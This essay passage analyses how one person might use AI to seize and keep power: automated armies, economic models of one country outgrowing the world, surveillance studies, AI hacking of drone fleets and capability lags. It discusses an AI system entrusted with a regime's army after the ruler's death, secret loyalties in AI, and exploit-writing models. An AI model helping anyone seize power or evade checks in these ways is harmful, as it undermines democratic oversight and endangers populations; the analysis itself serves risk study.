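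Some domestic coups would still alarm foreign powers. In Forethought's scenario, a company has to automate its research before it can build its own drone army. Foreign powers would see an intelligence recursion and might attack to protect themselves, perhaps without knowing that a coup was under way. The scheme could therefore block routes to power that depend on a sudden leap in AI, but it would do very little to stop a head of state who gradually replaces soldiers with obedient machines.

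### Whether AI removes the succession problem

Caplan's dilemma arises because a regime needs human officials who understand foreign technology, and those officials may lose faith in the regime. AI staff could study every foreign scientific journal instead, provided they stayed loyal. The ruler could then keep up with free countries while letting almost no one at home learn about them, which would be a third option besides Caplan's two unattractive ones.

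A ruler might also avoid choosing a human successor. Past rulers' attempts to put off death have gone badly. Clare recounts that Kim Il Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and that Kazakhstan's president Nazarbayev spent millions on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. A ruler could instead give an AI system control of the army and surveillance network, with instructions to preserve the regime's aims. Clare suggests that the ruler could keep those instructions from changing by making many copies of the system, using error-correcting software, and having the system move its code to new hardware as the old wore out. After the ruler's death this would no longer be one-person rule in the strict sense, though life under the regime might change little for its subjects.

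Error correction can preserve an AI system's file exactly, but it cannot make an old system good enough to compete with new ones. If rivals abroad keep improving their AI, the regime has to replace its own from time to time, and each replacement must be at least as loyal as the last. The ruler, or the AI left in charge, would face a version of Caplan's dilemma and have to choose between keeping a trusted system that falls behind and installing a better one that might have different aims. How serious this is depends on how reliably anyone can pass loyalty from one system to the next. A ruler with a worldwide monopoly could avoid the risk by halting AI progress.

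Perhaps the best remaining argument that foreign rivals matter to a ruler who has replaced people with AI is that their continued advances would force the regime to keep changing the systems it depends on. The rivals would no longer need to influence the regime's future leaders. The pressure to change would be weak, though, if defending a country took much less capable AI than conquering one.

### How foreign competition could help a ruler

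Rivalry between states also gives governments a reason to automate their forces. Clare notes that handing military decisions to AI currently meets strong resistance, but thinks competition could overcome it if AI were much faster and more efficient than human officers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect competition to make drones and AI in military command close to inevitable. Mowshowitz sees the same pressure beyond the armed forces. Anyone whose competitor makes full use of superintelligence may have to do the same or lose, and it is unclear how humans would then keep meaningful control.

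The international competition that prevents any country from dominating the world may also help one person take control of a country. In Davidson's scenario of an openly loyal army, tension with China makes it harder for legislators to insist on human soldiers, or to take ten years to decide whose orders a robot should obey.

The sabotage scheme restrains the race to superintelligence but not the race to build drones, so it does not remove this pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States stay competitive in military AI, including drones. Foreign competition does not require those drones to obey a single person, but precautions such as divided control take time, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to skip them.

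## The case that ruling the leading AI country leads to ruling the world

A ruler who worried about foreign rivals could try to get so far ahead of them that they no longer mattered. When introducing Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson said that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI. On this view, a ruler wouldn't need worldwide dominance before taking one country, but might gain it afterward.

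Someone who wants to rule the world has clear reasons to take over a country first. The head of an AI company has to fear the company's own government, which can send police to the data centre. A head of state doesn't have that problem, and also controls an army, a tax system and, in the United States, nuclear weapons.

Davidson also doubts that other countries would reverse a takeover of the leading AI country. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that other countries rarely manage to restore democracy after a coup, even in weak states without nuclear weapons. They would have a stronger motive to reverse a coup in the United States, but it would take far more effort. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the fear of nuclear retaliation could deter them once the plotters controlled the nuclear chain of command.

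The ruler would still have to extend control from one country to the rest of the world. One way is conquest, which depends on how quickly better AI leads to better weapons. Davidson examines an economic way in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025). He leaves out war, both as a way for the leading country to win and as something its rivals might start, and describes his conclusions as tentative.

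### How a modest lead could become enormous

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, which keeps their relative sizes the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. AGI here means AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. A country can now spend its output on more machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. With AGI, it could build AI and robots to do workers' jobs. These would produce more output, which would pay for more AI and robots, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. Economists call this superexponential growth.

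The essay illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting output and Y(t) is its output after t years. The economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies start at 3 and 2, and k is 0.01. At first they grow at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years, the larger one has reached 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 and the smaller one 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5. Three years later they are at about 300 and 6.

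| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | about 6 | 98% |

This is a toy model. Its equation gives the larger economy infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible, and it leaves out trade and the spread of technology.

The same thing happens to a lead measured in time. Forethought gives the example of an economy 50% larger than its rival, which is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, that lead is seven doublings and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on a downhill stretch although the time between them stays the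 same. In the central scenario of its model, developing countries that adopt AI late end up with about a fifth of the average income they would have had without the delay.

The leading country would end up with more than 99% of world output only if growth became extremely fast, with output doubling every couple of years. Davidson thinks the best possible technology might let output double within weeks, but he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If those economists are right, the leading country's share might hardly change, and its ruler would need some other way to dominate the world.

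### Why the leader would need more than half of world output

The first objection Davidson considers is trade. In the equation, each country grows using only its own output, but countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. In the example above, the economy of 2 could join with another of the same size to form a bloc of 4, which would outgrow the economy of 3.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with one another and had similar AI, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain for a larger share, because a country that shrinks relative to others when it stops trading can't credibly threaten to stop. So a country has to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

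Davidson cites Britain to argue that the United States might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1:3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8:3, and the American share would be a little over 70%. The same growth would take China's ratio from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two thirds of world output.

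Britain is a weak precedent for a share as high as 70%. Its rise took four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and it was conquering an empire for much of that time. Even in 1900, it produced only 8% of the world's output. The comparison makes it believable that a technological leader's share could rise several times over, but it provides little evidence about whether a country that already has a quarter of the world's output could reach 70%.

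A bloc would need less growth than the United States alone to produce most of the world's output. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of it. This is a very thin majority for a usurper to rely on. If the European Union refused to deal with whoever had overthrown American democracy, the bloc's share would fall to about 35%. A dictator in Washington would therefore probably need AI to raise the United States' own share above half.

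### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything its economy needs to keep growing, and advanced chips are the hardest to make alone. The most advanced ones require machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these chips.

Davidson thinks a determined country could withstand the loss of trade. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that already had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the others. The temporary loss wouldn't matter much if the economy doubled every year, or even every week. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output kept rising, but more slowly. Or it could threaten to withdraw to get terms that let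 it pull ahead without any break.

This assumes that both sides lose equally. Suppose instead that the United States has 60% of world output, and a break cuts American output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to two thirds. The American share falls to 43%, and the others can now outgrow the United States. In the discussion after the essay, Davidson himself gave a reason to worry about this, saying that ASML might demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a competitor whose AI had caught up.

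A dictator might be better placed than an elected president to accept an economic slump for the sake of later dominance, because voters couldn't remove the dictator, but this wouldn't give the dictator access to ASML's chipmaking machines.

### Whether a ruler could stop technology from spreading

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what the leading country has to invent. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology.

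AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that could improve its answers by reasoning for longer, it published a graph showing how the model's performance rose with the computing power it used. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Foreign developers can also train their models on the output of any AI they can buy access to, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

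Ordinary business would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States, so American companies with superintelligent AI could earn a lot by selling its services abroad. A German manufacturer might use American AI to build better robots in its existing factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for this business, the German manufacturer might keep most of the profit. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the US has a big lead in AI.

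A sale of this kind benefits both firms, but the buyer's country also learns something about how to make the product. The seller has no reason to weigh that against the price it receives. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban such sales, or allow them only when foreigners paid for what they learned as well as for the goods. A ban would make the government's own country poorer in the short run. AI companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors, and many Americans would dislike shutting out friendly democracies in order to dominate them.

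One-person rule would remove much of this resistance. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to automate the government and much of the economy could ban the sales and enforce the ban. Davidson gives this as one reason the United States might make such an effort, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A coup could, however, produce a coordinated economy without the agreement of allies or voters.

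For this purpose, the ruler would have to control both the army and what companies sell, including any software they send abroad, and would have to take power early. If American AI had already helped German firms build several generations of robots, those firms would still have the robots after a later ban.

The ban would also fail if foreigners could get similar AI from someone else. The ruler would therefore need a lead over other countries, although he could have taken and held the United States without one. In a 2026 interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warned that the United States might gain such a lead and control the most powerful AI almost alone. He also suggested that companies might keep their best systems for their own research instead of selling them, which would slow the spread of advanced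 AI even without a ban.

Davidson says diffusion is the part of the argument he is least certain about. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Forethought that people copying at human speed could not keep up with an economy in which superintelligent AI did the inventing.

### Partners who might be next

A group of countries that set out to outgrow the rest would also have to trust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of world output. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to start.

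They might begin anyway, as coup plotters do despite the risk that someone will later overthrow them. They might also use AI to make promises that none of them could break. Davidson puts more weight on two other answers. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together and give it a reason to exclude outsiders but not its own members. And if a single country outgrew the rest of the world, its government could stop half the country from breaking away.

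The last answer suits a dictator, who could hold the country together by force, but the appeal to ideology does not. Allies who had joined the United States to defend democracy would have little reason to believe that a usurper in Washington would keep them as allies once they were no longer useful.

One reader of the essay applied the objection to people inside the leading country. If a few of them owned the AI and no longer needed anyone else's work, they might have no reason to keep sharing their wealth. The reader wrote that a government could make them share, but that its power to resist the rich comes from the population, which would by then be poor. Under one-person rule, the government would not be on the population's side to begin with. A country's economy could therefore outgrow the rest of the world's while most of its citizens gained nothing.

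### Resources in space

A country could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but by far the largest resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could capture the rest might increase output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials first.

It is unclear whether new resources would turn a moderate lead into an overwhelming one. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised what was at stake and claimed their own share. To get nearly everything, it would have to gain a large advantage from going first or convince the others that it would leave them alone afterwards.

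Space could, however, make an existing lead permanent. Suppose the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually there is little left to invent, other countries catch up, and the American share falls. But if the United States has taken 90% of the solar system by then, it keeps that share even when everyone has the same technology.

If this is right, a ruler's lead in AI would have to last only until the ruler had secured the resources. After that, foreigners could have equally good AI and still be much weaker, because they would have far less energy and material. But the ruler would first need an industry capable of working on that scale in space, and rivals could catch up before then.

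### Whether a company could do it without a coup

An AI company would not need to take over a country if it could outgrow the rest of the world's economy by itself. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Once AI did far more mental work than people, that monopoly might give the company nearly all of the world's capacity for such work. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines.

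The world has roughly $400 trillion of this capital, far more than a company could buy. So Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital can reproduce itself every month, it doubles nine times and reaches $512 trillion. In the original essay, Davidson bet against this because he expected a doubling to take about a year soon after AGI. He later decided to start counting only after a burst of AI improving its own software, when it would be much more capable. This made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still bet against it.

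A company could refuse deals that spread its technology more easily than a free country could, because one management decides what it sells. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, since so much industrial capacity could also produce weapons. A coup would remove that obstacle and let one person control a whole country's trade as strictly as a company's. This is probably the best economic reason to take control of the country first, as Davidson suggests.

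### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Davidson treats diffusion mainly as something a government might or might not manage to stop. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) instead asks how strong diffusion would have to be to close the leader's lead. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that keeps growing by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough for it to matter.

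The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. A head start of 3 to 24 months opens these gaps. Copying and catch-up investment then tend to close them, but each gap can also widen the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

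When hardware is plentiful, four numbers decide whether the lead lasts. λx describes how the gap in quality changes by itself, and λz does the same for the gap in use. A negative value means that the gap shrinks, so at −0.14 it halves in about five years. ρ measures how much better AI increases use, and β measures how much wider use improves AI. The lead grows if either of these conditions holds:

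λx + λz > 0, or βρ > λxλz

Sytsma assumes that λz is always negative, so the first condition can hold only if λx is positive, which is the case of an intelligence explosion. The second condition can hold without an intelligence explosion if quality and use reinforce each other faster than diffusion closes the gaps. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are each 0.25, their product is 0.0625 and the lead grows.

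A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also keep the follower behind, because the leader can spend its higher income on more data centres and chips, use more AI and earn still more. If investment also adjusts quickly, the lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ), where μ measures how strongly a gap in income widens the gap in hardware, and λh describes how the hardware gap changes by itself. The lead can grow even if the technology spreads fairly freely.

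Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. In just over half of the runs (2,024), the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead tended to disappear. In the rest, it tended to grow slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30% higher than the follower's.

A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common. When investment adjusted slowly, 39% of runs reached that gap after a three-month head start and 58% after a two-year one. When it adjusted quickly, the figures were 46% and 62%. In every case, though, the lead tended to disappear in about a fifth of runs. In this model, the length of the head start affects how far ahead the leader gets within 20 years much more than whether the lead lasts.

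These percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range assumed for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight began with an intelligence explosion built in. More than three quarters of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Runs with an intelligence explosion therefore made up 96% of all the runs that reached that gap. The model supports the idea that an intelligence explosion could give its leader a lasting economic advantage, but it gives much less reason to expect such an advantage without an explosion.

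Reaching the hundredfold gap would also take years. In a blog post likewise titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without one. A usurper would have to stay in power and keep the country's economy working after a coup for that long before they could count on such a gap.

Foreign rivals could use those years to respond. Sytsma tested a policy of denying the leader chips and slowing its hardware construction, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Earlier action worked better, so rivals who waited until the leader's advantage was obvious might be too late.

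The ban on foreign sales in Davidson's argument would slow copying, but Sytsma's model suggests that it would also reduce the income and experience the leader could use to improve its AI and build more hardware. Sytsma doesn't model trade explicitly, so the results can't show which effect would be larger. A ruler might do better to sell AI abroad while keeping the best systems and most of the hardware at home.

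Even a hundredfold gap in income would not amount to ruling the world, and Sytsma explicitly does not claim that the leader could force others to obey. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Forethought that nuclear weapons would still be an obstacle. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. The economic route to world rule therefore still depends on a military advantage.

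## Whether a ruler needs the best AI or only enough AI

A ruler who is content with one country doesn't need to outgrow the world's economy or disable anyone's nuclear weapons. The ruler's AI only has to be good enough to control the people inside the country, and how good that is depends on who is resisting. If the ruler's robots can clear unarmed people from a square, they can still do it after someone abroad invents better ones. But keeping hackers out of the ruler's robots takes better AI as the hackers' tools improve.

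### A simple model of the two requirements

Suppose a single number could measure AI ability, the best AI improves by one point a month, and controlling an unarmed population requires AI at level 100. If the leading country reaches 100 in January 2030, a country six months behind gets there in July 2030, and a country two years behind in January 2032. After that, the lags make no difference to this task, because all three countries' rulers could leave their AI at 100 forever and still control their populations.

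*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar pattern, which it calls the "access effect". As developers learn to get more out of the same computing power, the biggest investor reaches a given capability first, and others with smaller budgets reach it later. If a ruler needs only a fixed level of AI to keep control, the access effect keeps increasing the number of countries where one person could rule alone. People in a country that is behind in AI are protected only until it reaches that level.

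The paper also describes a "performance effect", in which the larger investor already has something better by the time the smaller one gains a given capability. This matters if the ruler has to withstand an opponent who uses frontier AI. Suppose the ruler's defences can hold against AI up to 10 points better than the ruler's own, because the ruler owns the machines and the opponent has to break in. A ruler six months behind would then be safe, but one two years behind would be exposed, and would still be exposed in 2040 if the lag were still two years.

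| Lag behind the frontier | Reaches level 100 | Gap if the frontier gains 1 point a month | Gap if it gains 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2030 | 0 | 0 |
| Six months | July 2030 | 6 | 18 |
| Two years | January 2032 | 24 | 72 |

The dates assume progress of one point a month. The last column shows the gap if progress later speeds up. The ruler who was safely six months behind is still six months behind, but the gap is now 18 points.

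In symbols, the level of the ruler's AI, R, has to meet two conditions:

R ≥ F and R ≥ O − D

F is the fixed level, O is the level of the best AI an opponent can use, and D is the advantage the ruler gets from defending, set at 10 in the example. D could be negative if breaking into machines were easier than protecting them. Nobody has measured D, and real AI has no single level, since a system can be excellent at hacking and poor at controlling a robot's hands. The conditions are still useful for comparing opponents, because O is very different for a crowd of protesters than for a foreign intelligence service.

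### Watching an unarmed population

Against people who have neither weapons nor AI, only the fixed level matters. For surveillance, fairly old AI seems to go a long way.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China, using data from the early 2010s onward. Chinese police bought more of it after local unrest, so simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading. The economists instead looked at weather that makes unrest more likely, especially when people elsewhere in the country are already protesting. They asked whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition than in other prefectures.

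An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition, which is a typical difference between prefectures, reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought.

No one controlled the weather, but the police chose where to buy the technology, so another difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it barely passes a lenient statistical test. Beraja and his co-authors say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

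The finding about police jobs bears more directly on one-person rule. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. With the software, the state needed fewer people, but it still needed some to interpret the results and others to make arrests.

A more recent study of a larger set of protests points the same way. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, combines records of 136,330 protests in China with a map of cameras that its researchers made from 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. The researchers think this is because cameras make people careful about where they stand, while facial recognition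 lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. The link between facial recognition and fewer protests is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the weather comparison that the technology caused the decline.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land, and in 2022 a movement against COVID lockdowns grew for months despite heavy censorship. This rise doesn't contradict the other studies, because surveillance may be preventing some protests even while the total grows. But it suggests that China's present technology is well short of what a ruler would need to manage without the neighbourhood committees and local officials that the government still relies on heavily.

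Fear of being watched may have little effect by itself either. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, some of whom were reminded that the government might see what they did online. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. The effect was about six points among people who followed foreign media and less than one point among the rest. A reminder in a survey is a much milder threat than a police visit, so the experiment probably understates what a violent regime could achieve.

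A ruler doesn't seem to need frontier AI to watch people. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that states already build surveillance systems from abilities that widely available language models have, such as sorting texts by topic, picking out names and mapping who knows whom. Foreign suppliers can provide whatever else a state needs. Carrozza and colleagues think ready-made surveillance packages may matter most in countries that could never have built China's system themselves, and they mention Myanmar's military junta as an obvious customer. Through this access effect, more governments can acquire the technology even if it improves no further.

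### Using force against an unarmed population

Robots are not yet good enough to make arrests reliably, though they are improving quickly.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of general-purpose language models controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model practised ten household and light industrial tasks, then attempted each one ten times in unfamiliar rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time. But the models' 90 attempts to load a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

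Physical robots do worse on difficult work. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about half an hour and costs $115 in model usage. Playground also calculates that relative ability on its robot index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. If the three-month pace lasts another year, the best model would complete nine in ten of those tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to project from, but even completing a quarter would be a large improvement.

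A police robot would have to hold a struggling person without killing them, which is probably harder than handling a plate. A ruler who didn't mind killing people could manage with much cruder machines, such as armed drones, which don't need hands. So the fixed level of capability a ruler needs depends partly on how much violence the ruler is willing to use.

How capable a ruler's AI must be also depends on how the population resists. People can stay at home and refuse to work, and replacing a striking electrician takes far more capable robots than breaking up a march. Once the ruler has reached the required level, though, it stays roughly the same.

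A ruler might not need the best language model to control robots. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separate, pre-trained controller. A ruler with a second-rate language model could buy or copy a good controller.

### Opponents who download foreign models

The second condition starts to matter once the ruler's opponents have AI of their own. Open-weight models make that hard to prevent, because a model is a file that someone can carry across a border on a memory stick and run without an internet connection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year or less. To keep a national monopoly,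 a ruler would therefore have to take over the country's AI companies and confiscate computers with these graphics cards.

If the best AI dissidents have is a publicly available model, the ruler can download it too. Their AI then can't stay ahead of the ruler's for long unless the ruler is careless, and for defense the ruler only needs AI at least as good as theirs. A national monopoly may therefore be unnecessary as well as impossible.

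The two sides wouldn't have the same hardware. Suppose a dissident group has four graphics cards and the interior ministry has a data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips. Both use the same model, but the ministry can run far more copies of it. It can have them read every citizen's messages and search the police's own software for weaknesses, while the dissidents have to choose one or two things to work on. Forethought estimated that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, provided that AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. At that scale, control of computing power could matter much more than exclusive possession of a model.

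Computing power is also easier for a government to control, because large data centres are as hard to hide from the police as from foreign saboteurs. A ruler could seize the large data centres, license smaller ones and tolerate whatever AI people ran at home.

This works less well against an opponent who needs to succeed only once. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to attack the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published repairs for some security flaws but hadn't yet sent them to users. The model worked out from the repairs how to exploit the flaws in six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, which a small underground group could afford.

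Attacking a police drone would be harder. Firefox's code is public, but the dissidents would first have to capture a drone or find a sympathetic technician. Once they found a flaw, they would also need a way to reach the other drones. The experiment shows that money and model quality need not stop such a group, but the group might still fail.

Opponents could also rent AI instead of downloading it. A dissident with a satellite connection could use a frontier model in a foreign data centre. Even after seizing the country's own data centres, the ruler would then face the best AI that any foreign company was willing to provide. Cutting the connection might help, but it would also cut off businesses that the ruler relies on for revenue.

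### A foreign service with frontier AI

A foreign intelligence service could have the newest AI in the world, as well as its own data centres and trained hackers. An automated army would also be vulnerable to it in a way that a human army isn't. Bribing one colonel doesn't win over the others, but drones of the same type run the same program, so they all share any flaw in it until someone repairs it.

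Forethought argues that if one AI project is far better than the others at military research, its systems may design most of a country's forces. If those systems have to work in a hurry, they may reuse the same software and techniques, and a few flaws could then compromise most of the army. Forethought makes this argument about conspirators at home, but it applies equally to foreigners.

Davidson's precaution against secret loyalties, using AI from several companies, would also make the whole army harder to hack at once. But a sole ruler has a reason to avoid this, because each extra supplier might build in a loyalty to someone else. Even with several suppliers, every machine would need some way to recognise the ruler's orders, and that shared part would be an attractive target for hackers.

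The foreign service might help bring down the ruler without taking command of anything. If it disabled the capital's police drones on the night of a mass protest, the crowd might be able to overthrow the ruler. The same attack at a quiet time could achieve very little if the drones were working again two days later. Success would therefore depend heavily on timing and on having people in the country who were ready to act.

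### How much better AI helps an attacker

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives some idea of how suddenly an attacker's tools can improve. It reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The paper distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in.

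Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance at writing exploits. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In the simple model, that jump would widen a six-point gap to 13 points. A ruler who could withstand a gap of 10 points would then be vulnerable until their own AI caught up. So a ruler whose AI lags by a safe amount on average may still be vulnerable in some months.

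The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, after many of them had gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

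That is mildly good news for a ruler with older AI, who could use it to find most of the flaws in the regime's software before a foreign service did. But curl is an imperfect comparison, because many people and programs had searched its code before Mythos Preview did, while the control software of a new drone army would be secret, complicated and perhaps rushed.

It is also unclear how well these abilities carry over to a defended target. The British government's AI Security Institute reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI adds that the model completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, when no other model had completed it. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute's researchers could not determine whether the model could do real harm to well-defended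 systems. Anthropic has since released stronger versions, so these results are best read as a minimum for what a foreign service could now use.

### Isolation and patching

A ruler could stop many attacks by keeping the machines off the internet. But a ruler who commands an army alone still needs a way to send it orders and to install new software, and an attacker could use either route. Isolation can therefore fail against a capable foreign service. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. Iran replaced the centrifuges and carried on, so even a successful attack may not do lasting damage.

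Isolation would also limit the robots. The most capable language models run in data centres, so robots that use them have to wait for responses. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on robots controlled by language models, lists slow internet connections and slow models as causes of delay between commands. An isolated robot avoids the network delay but has to use a less capable model that fits on board. That model may be adequate against a crowd, because the capability needed for that task is fixed. A ruler could reasonably accept less intelligent police robots if they were harder to reach.

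The other main defence is patching, or repairing flaws before someone exploits them. The ruler has the advantage of owning the code and can take time to search it for flaws before the robots enter service. Forethought recommends that governments use powerful AI to strengthen critical systems in this way. But a ruler two years behind the frontier would search with much weaker AI than the attacker's and would miss some flaws the attacker could find.

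Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would also have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. As the Firefox experiment shows, attackers can use a public repair to find the flaw it fixes, and every machine stays vulnerable until it receives the update. A ruler whose robots used public software would therefore have to update them almost as soon as each repair appeared. Secret software would avoid this problem, but the ruler's own staff or AI would have to find all the flaws without outside help. The system that sends updates to the whole army would also need protection, since anyone who captured it could reprogram every robot.

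The ruler could also keep some forces that no hacker can disable, such as human guards with rifles and vehicles without computers, in case the drones failed. But those guards would have to be willing to fight, so the ruler would need to keep them happy even while the drones worked, much as Hume's sultan had to keep his mamluks happy.

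## How long a lead in AI lasts

A ruler must stay close behind the AI frontier just to keep foreign hackers out of the police drones, but to dominate other countries, the ruler needs them to stay far behind. Both depend on how quickly followers catch up, which in recent years has usually taken months rather than years.

### How to measure a lag

The usual method is to take the follower's present score on some test and find the date on which the leader first reached it. If C(t) is the follower's best score on date t, and F(s) is the leader's best score on date s, the lag is:

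L(t) = t − (the earliest date s on which F(s) ≥ C(t))

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which was about as good as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had released that model 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, then suddenly drops.

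This method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A ruler making plans would rather know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be very different. Suppose the leader is at 100 points and gains 10 a year, while the follower is at 95 and gains 5. The leader passed 95 six months ago, but the follower needs another year to reach 100. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

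### Open and closed models

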